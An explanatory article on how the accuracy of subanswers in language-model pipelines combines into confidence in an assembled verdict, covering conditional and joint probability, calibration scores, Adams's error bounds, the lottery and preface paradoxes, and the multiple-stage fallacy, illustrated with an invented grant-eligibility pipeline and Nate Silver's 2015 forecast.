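# How errors combine when an answer is assembled from several subanswers, and how confident the final answer should be

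## What an assembled answer is and what it means for its confidence to be right

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question in one go. For harder questions, developers often build a *pipeline*, which splits the question into parts, has one or more language models answer them, and joins the results. Hospitals and researchers have tried pipelines for matching patients to clinical trials and choosing studies for literature reviews. Each step can go wrong, so anyone who relies on the final answer needs to know how likely it is to be right. That likelihood depends on how accurate the steps are and how their errors combine.

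### The grant example

Suppose a foundation funds an application only if five conditions hold. The applicant must be a registered charity, work in the foundation's region, have a yearly income under £500,000, propose a project of at most two years, and hold no other grant from the foundation. A pipeline sends the application to a language model five times, each time with a yes-or-no question about one condition. Ordinary code then prints "eligible" if all five replies are "yes", and "ineligible" otherwise.

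Each condition gives a *premise*, a statement that must be true for the conclusion to follow, such as "the applicant is a registered charity". A *subanswer* is the model's reply on a premise, and it may be right or wrong. The lines of code are the joining rule, and the verdict they print is the *assembled answer*. The claim that all five premises are true is a *conjunction*.

The example is invented, but it resembles a real case. MIT Solve's *The Future of Grant Making* describes a trial of a screener built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The screener was most reliable on basic eligibility requirements of this kind.

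Real joining rules are often a little more complicated. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) had models judge research papers against inclusion criteria (IC) and exclusion criteria (EC), then joined the judgments with formulas such as "(IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2)". *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) gives a rule with three outcomes: a patient who meets any exclusion criterion is ineligible, a patient who meets none but fails an inclusion criterion is irrelevant to the trial, and everyone else is eligible.

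A pipeline can also let the model write the overall verdict. Huotala and colleagues point out that this verdict may contradict the model's own judgments on the criteria, for instance if the model writes the verdict first. A fixed rule removes that risk, but one wrong judgment can then exclude a relevant paper. When Huotala and colleagues switched eight recent models to the fixed rule, screening performance fell only slightly.

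An assembled answer needs a rule for missing information. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that matches patients to trials. Language models translate the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logic, and a solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, derives the verdict. The models can still misread the documents, but the step from their readings to the verdict is provably correct. VERDICT counts a patient as eligible if nothing on file or supplied by a default policy conflicts with the requirements, and it lists what it had to assume about the rest. "Eligible" can therefore mean "not ruled out so far", which is a weaker claim than five confirmed conditions, so a confidence figure for one does not apply to the other.

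The grant rule is also simpler because its five conditions are the whole rule, so an application is eligible exactly when all five premises are true. In a valid argument, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic and Probability*), but the conclusion can still be true when a premise is false. For example, *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) notes that demanding a match on every criterion often excludes patients who may still be eligible under fewer, more practical constraints.

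### True premises, right subanswers, true conclusions

People easily confuse the probabilities that a premise is true, that a subanswer is right, and that the conclusion is true.

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 applicants are registered charities, and the model call that checks charity status is right 95% of the time, for charities and non-charities alike. Before the call, the premise that an applicant is a charity has a 90% chance of being true, and the subanswer has a 95% chance of being right. Once the model has replied, the confidence should instead depend on which answer it gave. Of the 900 charities, the call returns "yes" for 855 and "no" for 45. Of the 100 other applicants, it returns "no" for 95 and "yes" for 5. So 855 of its 860 "yes" answers are right (99.4%), but only 95 of its 140 "no" answers are (68%). The confidence also depends on how common the condition is. If a condition held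 for only 200 of every 1,000 applicants, a call with the same 95% accuracy would be right in 190 of its 230 "yes" answers, or about 83%.

Such gaps occur in practice. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tested a language-model screener on 959 proposals to a national funding programme. Unlike a pipeline of the grant type, it made only one judgment per proposal, on whether the aims fitted the call. It agreed with the selection committee on 72% of proposals. The committee had selected 148 (61%) of the 244 proposals it let through and rejected 540 (76%) of the 715 it turned away. The overall figure of 72% was therefore too high for the proposals it let through and too low for those it turned away. For trial criteria, *TrialMatchAI* (2025) reports a smaller difference in an expert review, with accuracies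 of 88.8% for the label "Met" and 91.1% for "Not Met".

Models can also confuse these probabilities. Huotala and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and they rewrote their instructions to say that the number meant the probability that the criterion was met, because a model might otherwise report how certain it was of its answer. If a model's answer is that an applicant is almost certainly not a charity, the probability that the applicant is a charity should be close to 0, while the model's certainty in its answer should be close to 1.

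Published scores differ in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting, compares the stated probability that an event will happen with whether it happened. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability that the model's final answer is correct. Both studies report a "calibration error", but the two numbers measure errors in different things.

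The pipeline's final verdict is "eligible" only when all five subanswers are "yes", so an "eligible" verdict is right exactly when all five subanswers are right. An "ineligible" verdict can be right even when some subanswers are wrong. If the model wrongly reports that the applicant's income is too high and also overlooks an existing grant from the foundation, two subanswers are wrong, but the verdict is still correct because the existing grant disqualifies the applicant. Li and colleagues make the general point that models that reason in steps can reach a correct answer through unreliable steps or a wrong answer through sound ones.

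So the two verdicts need separate confidence figures, and in grant-making their errors also have different consequences. Nagarajappa and colleagues stress that later peer review can reject a proposal that got through by mistake, whereas a proposal wrongly turned away never reaches an expert. Their screener turned away 175 of the 323 proposals that the committee had selected. Most of the arithmetic of assembled answers concerns verdicts like "eligible", for which everything has to be right at once.

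Even there, the link between the parts and the whole depends on how the pipeline works. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) study agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps, often with tools such as search engines. They point out that the rule "the run succeeds only if every step succeeds" holds only if nothing can repair a failed step later. An agent that repeats a failed search may still reach the right answer. The grant pipeline handles each question once and never returns to it, so the rule applies.

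### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

Suppose the foundation's staff check the facts in 100 applications for which the charity call and the income call both returned "yes". They find both subanswers right in 86 cases, only the charity subanswer right in 4, only the income subanswer right in 4, and both wrong in 6.

The *marginal probability* is the probability that one subanswer is right, taken by itself. It is 90% for the charity subanswer, because 86 + 4 of the 100 were right, and also 90% for the income subanswer.

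The *conditional probability* is the probability that one subanswer is right given that certain others are right. The income subanswer was right in 86 of the 90 applications where the charity subanswer was right (95.6%), but in only 4 of the 10 where the charity subanswer was wrong. This could happen if both calls relied on the same badly scanned annual report.

The *joint probability* is the probability that all the subanswers are right, which is 86% for these two. It equals a marginal multiplied by the matching conditional: 0.90 × 0.956 = 0.86. Multiplying the two marginals instead (the *product rule*) gives 81%, which is too low here, because the product rule is guaranteed to be correct only if the errors are independent.

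The same definitions apply to all five calls. The joint probability is the share of "eligible" verdicts in which all five subanswers are right, and for the grant this is also the probability that the verdict is true. Marginals of around 90% are realistic. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (2025) tested trial matching on hospital records and reports accuracy from 84% to 97% across eight kinds of criterion, though the 84% came from only 32 cases. Marginals are the easiest figures to collect because a developer can test each call separately. The joint probability takes more work because someone has to check all five subanswers on the same applications.

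### How to score a stated confidence

A pipeline may attach a confidence to its verdict, such as "eligible, 90%". This number can only be judged over many answers, because any one applicant either is eligible or isn't. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. Of all the answers given at 90%, 90% should be right.

The table below covers 20 "eligible" verdicts that staff have checked. The pipeline gave ten of them at 90% confidence and ten at 60%.

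| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Squared error, each right answer | Squared error, each wrong answer | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.70 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.80 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 60% | | | | 4.50 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.15. The pipeline is overconfident because its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy in both groups.

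The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right answer at 90% has a squared difference of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one has (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The squared differences for the 20 answers sum to 4.50, so the Brier score is 4.50 / 20 = 0.225. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always states 50% gets 0.25 whatever the outcomes are.

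A forecaster who knows only that 12 of the 20 verdicts are right could replace the pipeline's numbers with a constant 60%. There is then a single group, with a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 60%, so the ECE is zero. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't help an officer who has time to double-check ten of the files decide which ten to choose. Lin and colleagues give the standard caveat that a constant equal to the overall success rate is always calibrated. The constant forecaster's Brier score is (12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.240, slightly worse than that of the overconfident pipeline, whose numbers at least separate the better verdicts from the worse. A third forecaster who kept the pipeline's two groups but stated 80% and 40% would also have an ECE of zero, and a Brier score of 0.200.

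These differences follow from a way of splitting the Brier score into three parts, which Lin and colleagues credit to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The score equals a base term set by the overall success rate, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones. For the pipeline in the table, that is 0.240 + 0.025 − 0.040 = 0.225. The constant forecaster receives neither the penalty nor the reward. The Brier score is also *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 90% gives a worse one of 0.17.

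ECE has two further weaknesses. The first is that it depends on how the analyst groups the answers. If the 60% group had contained seven right answers instead of four, its gap would be 0.10 in the other direction, and the ECE over the two groups would be 0.10. If the analyst then merged the groups, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would drop to zero even though the answers were the same. Li and colleagues use 20 groups, while *LLM-as-a-Prophet* uses 10. The second weakness, noted in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), is that where accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE. If 95% of the verdicts are right, a pipeline that assigns 97% confidence to every verdict has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence values don't help a reader identify the wrong ones.

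Small samples also make calibration hard to judge. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten answers at 90% will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time, so the first row of the table is weak evidence of overconfidence. A good test needs hundreds of checked answers, and for an assembled answer each check must cover the whole verdict.

Calibrating each call separately is not enough to calibrate the whole run, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin. Suppose two steps both succeed if the coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half of the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is calibrated for each, and the whole run also succeeds half of the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, 50% is still calibrated for each step, but the run never succeeds. Checking that the stated confidences obey the laws of probability, a property known as *coherence*,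 does not solve the problem either, because they can be consistent with one another and still be inaccurate.

An officer who sees "eligible, 90%" therefore needs to know how confident the verdict should be, given how often each of the five subanswers is right and how their errors are correlated. The officer also needs to know whether pipelines tend to state a higher figure than that, which can be settled only by checking whether their verdicts are correct.

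## How to combine the probabilities of several premises

An officer who has a separate probability for each of the five conditions needs one figure for the verdict, and there are two ways to get it by multiplication. The *chain rule* uses conditional probabilities and always gives the right figure. The product rule needs only the marginal probabilities, but it can be far off. For an "eligible" verdict, all five replies are "yes", so each subanswer is right exactly when its premise is true. "A premise at 95%" can therefore mean that the premise is 95% likely to be true or that the subanswer is 95% likely to be right.

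### The chain rule and the product rule

Take the 100 applications for which staff checked the charity and income subanswers, and suppose the other three calls also replied "yes" on all of them. The charity subanswer was right in 90 applications, and in 86 of those 90 the income subanswer was right too. Staff now check the other conditions. The region subanswer was right in 84 of those 86, the project-length subanswer in 83 of those 84, and the subanswer about other grants in 80 of those 83. The chain rule multiplies these shares:

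90/100 × 86/90 × 84/86 × 83/84 × 80/83 = 80/100

Each numerator cancels against the next denominator, which leaves the share of applications in which everything was right. This works however the errors depend on one another, as Lin and colleagues note. For premises A₁ to Aₙ the general form is:

P(all true) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given A₁ to Aₙ₋₁)

The order of the premises makes no difference to the result.

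Staff who have checked all five conditions on the same files can simply count the 80. When nobody has that count, a developer can use the chain rule to determine which numbers to multiply. Each conditional factor can be estimated only from the cases in which every earlier premise was right, so the usable data shrink quickly. With 20 independent premises that are each right 90% of the time, a sample of 1,000 checked applications leaves about 135 for estimating the last factor.

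Suppose the region subanswer was right in 96 of all 100 applications, the project-length subanswer in 97 and the subanswer about other grants in 95. The product rule then gives 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.72, eight points below the true 80%.

Multiplying the premises' individual probabilities gives the exact probability that all are true if each premise's probability stays the same given that the earlier ones are true, which independence guarantees. Independence must hold for the whole set, not just for each pair. Suppose three subanswers depend on two coin tosses. The first is right if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin lands heads, and the third if the coins differ. Each is right half of the time and any two are independent, so the product rule gives one in eight. But all three can never be right together, because the third is wrong whenever both coins land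 heads.

For independent premises that all have the same probability, the joint probability is as follows.

| Number of premises | Each at 90% | Each at 95% | Each at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 69 | 0.07% | 3% | 49.98% |

If each premise has a 99% probability of being true, the joint probability falls below one half at 69 premises. At 95% this happens at 14 premises, and at 90% at 7. The number of premises is approximately 0.69 divided by the error probability of one premise.

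### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

A developer who knows only the probability of each premise can still find upper and lower bounds on the joint probability. It can't exceed the probability of the weakest premise, which is 90% for the 100 applications, because the five subanswers can't all be right more often than the charity subanswer is.

The lower limit on the joint probability is 1 minus the sum of the error probabilities. The subanswers on the 100 applications contained 10 + 10 + 4 + 3 + 5 = 32 errors. In the worst case, each error falls in a different application, which makes 32 verdicts wrong and leaves 68 right, so the lower limit is 68%. The true figure was 80% because the 32 errors fell in only 20 applications.

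Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the case of two premises with a matchbox 1 unit long. Two matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lie lengthwise in the box. The length of each match represents the probability of one premise, and the length of their overlap represents the probability that both are true. The matches measure 1.7 in total, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. They can't overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

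For ten premises the limits and the product are:

| Each premise at | Lower limit | Product | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

When each premise has a 95% probability, the product can be at most 10 points too high but as much as 35 points too low, depending on how the errors correlate. At 99%, the product can hardly be too high, because it is already close to the lower limit.

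Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams, in work from 1966 and 1975, with first recognising how much the lower limit matters for reasoning. Adams worked on a question that logic textbooks mostly skip, namely what a valid argument is worth when nobody is certain of its premises. In 1975 Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, defined the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Two premises at 99% therefore guarantee a conclusion of at least 98%. (The conclusion may be more probable still if it can be true when a premise is false.)

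Adams and Levine also prove that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 1 if the sum is more than 1. An "eligible" verdict needs all five premises, so someone who knows only each premise's individual probability can't guarantee that the verdict's probability is above 68%. If an argument needs twenty premises, each with a probability of 95%, the conclusion's probability can be zero.

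A conclusion is more certain if it still follows when some of the premises are false. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats needs every report to be true. If each report has a 1% chance of being false, the uncertainties add up to 10, and because a probability can't exceed 1, this sum puts no useful limit on the chance that the conclusion is false. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats doesn't need any particular report to be true. It fails only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are false, and the chance of that is at most 629 × 0.01 / 30, or 21%, however the errors depend on one another.

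Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, whereas the lower limit follows from the laws of probability alone. Comparing the lower limit with the probability calculated under independence shows roughly how much of a stated confidence depends on that assumption. For ten premises at 95%, the lower limit is 50%, and assuming independence gives about 60%.

The lower limit also requires the argument to be valid, as two examples from Edgington show. Suppose it is 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. Then it is at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Now suppose it is 90% likely that Mary will beat John at tennis, and 80% likely that John will beat Sue. Nothing follows about whether Mary will beat Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats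 Sue. If a pipeline combines its subanswers by an invalid argument like this one, their accuracy doesn't guarantee that the final answer is accurate.

### How accurate each premise must be

The same arithmetic can be reversed to find how probable each premise must be for the conclusion to reach a given probability. For ten independent premises to support a 90% conclusion, each needs a probability of 0.9^(1/10), or about 98.95%. Five premises need about 97.9% each, and twenty need about 99.5%.

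A designer who doesn't want to assume independence can divide the permitted error by the number of premises. If each of ten premises has at most a 1% chance of being false, the probability that all ten are true is at least 90%, however they depend on each other. Assuming independence would only lower the probability required of each premise from 99% to about 98.95%, so the assumption makes little difference for a target this high.

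The premises needn't share the permitted error equally. For 90% confidence in a verdict on a grant, the error probabilities of its five premises can add up to 10%. If a lookup in the public register of charities went wrong 0.4% of the time, the other four premises could each have an error rate of 2.4%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive the same threshold for pipelines that check each intermediate result and retry after a rejection. With N steps and a permitted failure probability of δ, the error rate among accepted results must stay below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), which is about 1.05% for ten steps and a 10% chance of failure. This error rate is the chance that an accepted result is wrong when every earlier one is right, so the chain rule justifies multiplying the steps' success probabilities without assuming independence.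 Liu and colleagues present the threshold as a worst-case guarantee, and a system that can repair its errors may manage with less accurate steps.

Showing that a call meets such a standard is harder than calculating the standard. A call that is right 97% of the time will make at most one error in 100 checks about a fifth of the time, and could then be mistaken for one that is right 99% of the time. Ten independent calls at 97% have a 74% chance of all being right, well short of the target.

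### How a little overconfidence grows

Suppose each of the five grant subanswers is stated with 97% confidence, but such subanswers are right only 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the stated confidences multiply to 0.97⁵, or 86%, while the true joint probability is 0.90⁵, or 59%. An overstatement of 7 percentage points on each premise therefore becomes 27 points on the verdict. With ten premises, the figures are 74% and 35%. The gap peaks at about 43 points with 17 premises, then shrinks because both probabilities approach zero.

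The stated confidences imply an error rate of 3% per premise, but the real rate is 10%, more than three times as high. The ratio is roughly the same for the verdict, which has a 41% chance of being wrong against a stated 14%. A 7-point gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy therefore matters much more near the top of the scale than in the middle. Calls listed in a test report as "97% stated, 90% observed" may look nearly calibrated, and for a single call that could be good enough.

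Stating some probabilities too high and others too low does less harm than misstating them all in the same direction, because the errors partly cancel. If the five true probabilities are all 90% and the stated ones are 95%, 85%, 92%, 88% and 90%, the product is still 59%.

When errors tend to occur together, the product of the premises' true probabilities is lower than the probability that all the premises are correct, which can hide part of the overconfidence in the stated confidences. Lin and colleagues point out that if the product of the stated confidences is far above the real success rate, this kind of dependence can't be the whole explanation, and the stated confidences themselves need checking.

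### The lottery and the preface

Many pipelines don't combine the probabilities at all. The joining rule treats every "yes" as true, and the officer sees "eligible" with no probability attached. Philosophers have debated this kind of reasoning for more than sixty years, mostly through two paradoxes.

According to *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012), Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox at a meeting in 1959. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If a high probability is ever enough for accepting a statement, it is rational to accept, for each ticket, that it won't win. But if accepting several statements means accepting their conjunction, it is also rational to accept that no ticket will win, even though everyone knows that one will.

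In the lottery, the probability of the conjunction equals Adams's lower limit. Each of the million premises has a one-in-a-million chance of being false. These chances add up to 1, so the lower limit is zero, and the actual probability is also zero because exactly one premise is false. The product rule would give 37%.

Makinson published the paradox of the preface in 1965. An author believes each statement in their book but acknowledges in the preface that errors must surely remain. Each belief seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true. The paradox doesn't require a lottery or exact probabilities. If a book contains 500 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.7%, so the author is right to expect errors.

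In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven describes the problem as a clash between three principles that each seem plausible but can't all be true. The first, which he calls the Lockean Thesis, is that it is rational to believe a statement if and only if it is rational to give it a degree of belief above some threshold close to 1. The second is that if it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe their conjunction. The third is that it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

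The same problem can arise in the grant pipeline with only five premises. Suppose the foundation will act on any claim that is at least 90% likely. If the five premises are independent and each is 95% likely, every premise meets that threshold, but their conjunction is only 77% likely and does not.

### What the replies mean for a pipeline of bare answers

One response is to ignore the problem. Makinson describes a "quick and dirty" policy, common in early work on reasoning in artificial intelligence, that treats a statement as certain once it passes the threshold and combines it with others until it is rejected. A pipeline that passes on answers without their probabilities does the same. Makinson thinks this is foolhardy when probabilities are available, though he grants that people sometimes have to reason this way when they can't do the sums. Software has no such difficulty multiplying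 five numbers.

The policy also depends on something discarding wrong answers, which evidently does not always happen even when there is evidence against them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together, using a language model to annotate the runs. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was recorded before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures leave out successful corrections.

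Kyburg's own reply, in *Conjunctivitis* (1970), was to give up or at least qualify the principle about conjunctions. On his view, it can be reasonable to accept each of the five premises and unreasonable to accept that the applicant is eligible. The verdict itself therefore has to pass the threshold, and the five answers alone don't contain the information needed to check this. The developer has to measure separately how accurate each call is, and preferably how often all five are right together.

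Others would accept only what is certain. Kyburg objected in 1963 that this would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world, and a pipeline built on it would answer "unknown" to nearly every application. A milder version, which suits pipelines well, raises the threshold as the number of premises grows. If each of the five calls replies "yes" only when its premise is at least 98% likely, the error probabilities add up to at most 10%, so the verdict is at least 90% likely however the premises depend on one another. No threshold below 100% is safe for every number of premises, because in a large enough lottery "this ticket will lose" passes the threshold for every ticket, even though one must win. But the grant pipeline always has five premises. Raising the threshold looks like the best option for a developer who has to pass on bare answers, as long as the 98% is accurate.

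Makinson drew a different lesson from the preface, that it can be rational to hold beliefs that can't all be true. A pipeline that compiles 500 findings for a literature review could follow the textbook author's example and present every finding with a warning that some are probably wrong. That is honest and useful for readers who use the findings one at a time, but it is little help to the grants officer, whose verdict depends on every premise being true. Makinson also proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which loses some reliability with each use, by an amount that can be calculated. The simplest way for a pipeline to calculate this loss is to add up the error probabilities of the answers it joins.

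Edgington would replace all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. Joining two nearly certain beliefs is then approximately safe, but joining many isn't, because each one can add uncertainty. She also argues that all-or-nothing beliefs are too crude to guide action. Two people may both believe that there will be no storm at sea, but the one who is virtually certain takes a boat out, while the one who thinks this only slightly more likely than not stays ashore. Similarly, the officer can't tell a premise at 99% from one at 55% if the answer to both is just "yes". On Edgington's view, the calls should return probabilities, and the joining rule should combine them.

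If the calls reply with words such as "probably" and a language model writes the verdict, the model may combine those words incorrectly. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short inferences with such words. One inference was that if Savir will probably be at the party and Ashwin will probably be there, then probably both will. This doesn't follow, because two premises at 60% can have a joint probability anywhere between 20% and 60%. On this and two other invalid patterns combined, when the question contained no negation, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected the inferences 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 87% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 65%. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so models may do better with it on.

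## Why multiplied estimates can come out too low

When each stated confidence is slightly too high, the product is much too high. But a careful person who lists the steps to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them can also end up with an estimate far below the truth. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his objection that the method can make almost any proposition look improbable, including things that go on to happen. He blames three habits: multiplying marginal probabilities where conditional ones are needed, avoiding probabilities near 1, and counting a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

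### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's explanation that a 50% chance at each stage gives 2% overall (more exactly, 0.5⁶, or 1.6%).

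One surprising outcome doesn't prove that a low probability was wrong, and Yudkowsky grants that Trump's chances may have looked poor in advance. He criticizes the estimates for the later stages. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of nomination at 75%. A forecaster could get close to the market price by estimating an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention, which multiply to 72%.

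Silver had raised his estimate a little by then. Fortune (2016) reports that in early January he was giving Trump 12 or 13%. At least four stages still lay ahead, and at 50% each they would have given 6%, so he was evidently no longer relying on the original calculation. In May he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate (quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). With six equal stages, 10% overall requires 68% at each stage and 15% requires 73%, which is about 20 points above the original 50%.

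According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver explained that his early forecasts didn't come from a statistical model, that there had been too few comparable candidates to justify so low a figure, and that he had been overconfident. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, think this explanation misses the main fault, which was ignoring that the stages depend on one another. Whatever helps a candidate through one stage tends to help in the next, and winning itself builds momentum.

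### What passing a stage reveals

A made-up example shows how much dependence between stages can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that Trump's support is solid and an 80% chance that it is soft. Trump has a 90% chance of passing any given stage if his support is solid, and a 40% chance if it is soft. His overall chance of passing any single stage is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, the same as in Silver's list.

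| Stage | Chance of passing, given all earlier passes | Chance of passing every stage so far | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% | 1.6% |

The marginal probability for each stage is correct, but multiplying them gives a result that is too low by a factor of seven. This happens because each pass is evidence that the support is solid, which makes later passes more likely. After four passes, the probability of solid support has risen from 20% to 86%, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 72%.

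The Arbital page acknowledges that Silver knew about conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty is psychological, because a forecaster who only imagines Trump winning the first four stages revises their opinion much less than one who watches it happen.

Imagining that the earlier stages have passed is hard for another reason too. People often estimate the chance of a surprising event because other people consider it likely. If the event then passes stage after stage, the forecaster has evidence that those people understand something, without necessarily learning what it is. The forecaster should therefore move towards those people's odds on the next stage too, but will struggle to do so while still finding their own reasons convincing, especially when the passes are hypothetical.

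Dependence can lower the later factors as well as raise them. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out that success at one stage can reduce the odds of success at the next. For example, a candidate who wins early by attacking everyone may find no allies at the convention.

Philosophers of religion had a similar dispute over "dwindling probabilities". Alvin Plantinga objected that Richard Swinburne's case for Christianity chained together so many hypotheses that its probability must shrink with each one. Biola University's *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities* gives the philosopher McGrew's reply: the later hypotheses come with their own evidence, and with that evidence added, the whole conjunction can be more probable than its first member was before. This breaks no law of probability, because the two figures rest on different evidence. Likewise, if the fourth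 call in a pipeline finds a document that also bears on the first premise, the first probability needs revising before anyone multiplies, or the product will not fully reflect the new evidence.

### Reluctance to go near 100%

The second habit, lowering each estimate to be cautious, makes the final estimate too low even when the stages are independent. If six stages each have a true probability of 90%, the conclusion has a probability of 53%. An estimator who lowers each stage to 80% gets 26%, and one who lowers each to 70% gets 12%. Both 80% and 70% look reasonable for any single stage.

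The effect grows with the number of stages. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, one character imagines a claim whose correct probability is 90%. An opponent splits it into 24 subclaims, and a listener who gives each one 95% and assumes independence arrives at only 29%. Getting back to 90% would require giving each subclaim 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. The character takes this as a sign that the subclaims were never independent and that the split was a bad one. A commenter adds that someone who won't go above 80% on any of ten steps can't reach a final answer above about 11% (0.8¹⁰), whatever the facts are.

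Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk of estimating too low, because they have learned that events given 90% often happen less than 90% of the time. That lesson is correct, and the five grant subanswers stated at 97% but right only 90% of the time are an example of it. General advice to be bolder or more modest is therefore of little use, and a measured rate is needed to settle the matter. If tests show that each of five independent grant calls is right 98% of the time when it replies "yes", confidence in the verdict should be 90%. A developer who enters 90% for each call "to be safe" applies the same caution five times and gets 59%.

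### Conclusions that don't need every premise

If a conclusion can be true even though some premise fails, its probability is:

P(conclusion) = P(conclusion if all hold) × P(all hold) + P(conclusion if some fail) × P(some fail)

Suppose the question is whether the foundation will *fund* an application, not just whether the application is eligible, and there is a 60% chance that all five conditions hold. If they do, funding is 95% likely, because the money occasionally runs out. If any condition fails, funding is still 20% likely, because the board may waive it. The probability of funding is therefore 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.08 = 65%.

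Stopping at 60% would cause only a small error there. But if the joint probability were 10%, the same formula would give 0.095 + 0.18 = 0.275, nearly three times the product. The second term matters most when the product is small, which is when people cite a product to dismiss something. For plain eligibility under the original rule, the second term is zero.

Joe Carlsmith used six premises to estimate the risk that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and put the chance that all six are true at about 5%. In a passage quoted in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise, and calls the adjustment unprincipled. It implies a 1 or 2% chance of catastrophe if some premise fails. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential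 risk?”*, Nate Soares multiplies his own figures for three premises (85%, 95% and 95%) to get 77%. He says this seems a bit too low, partly because he hasn't corrected properly for the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover.

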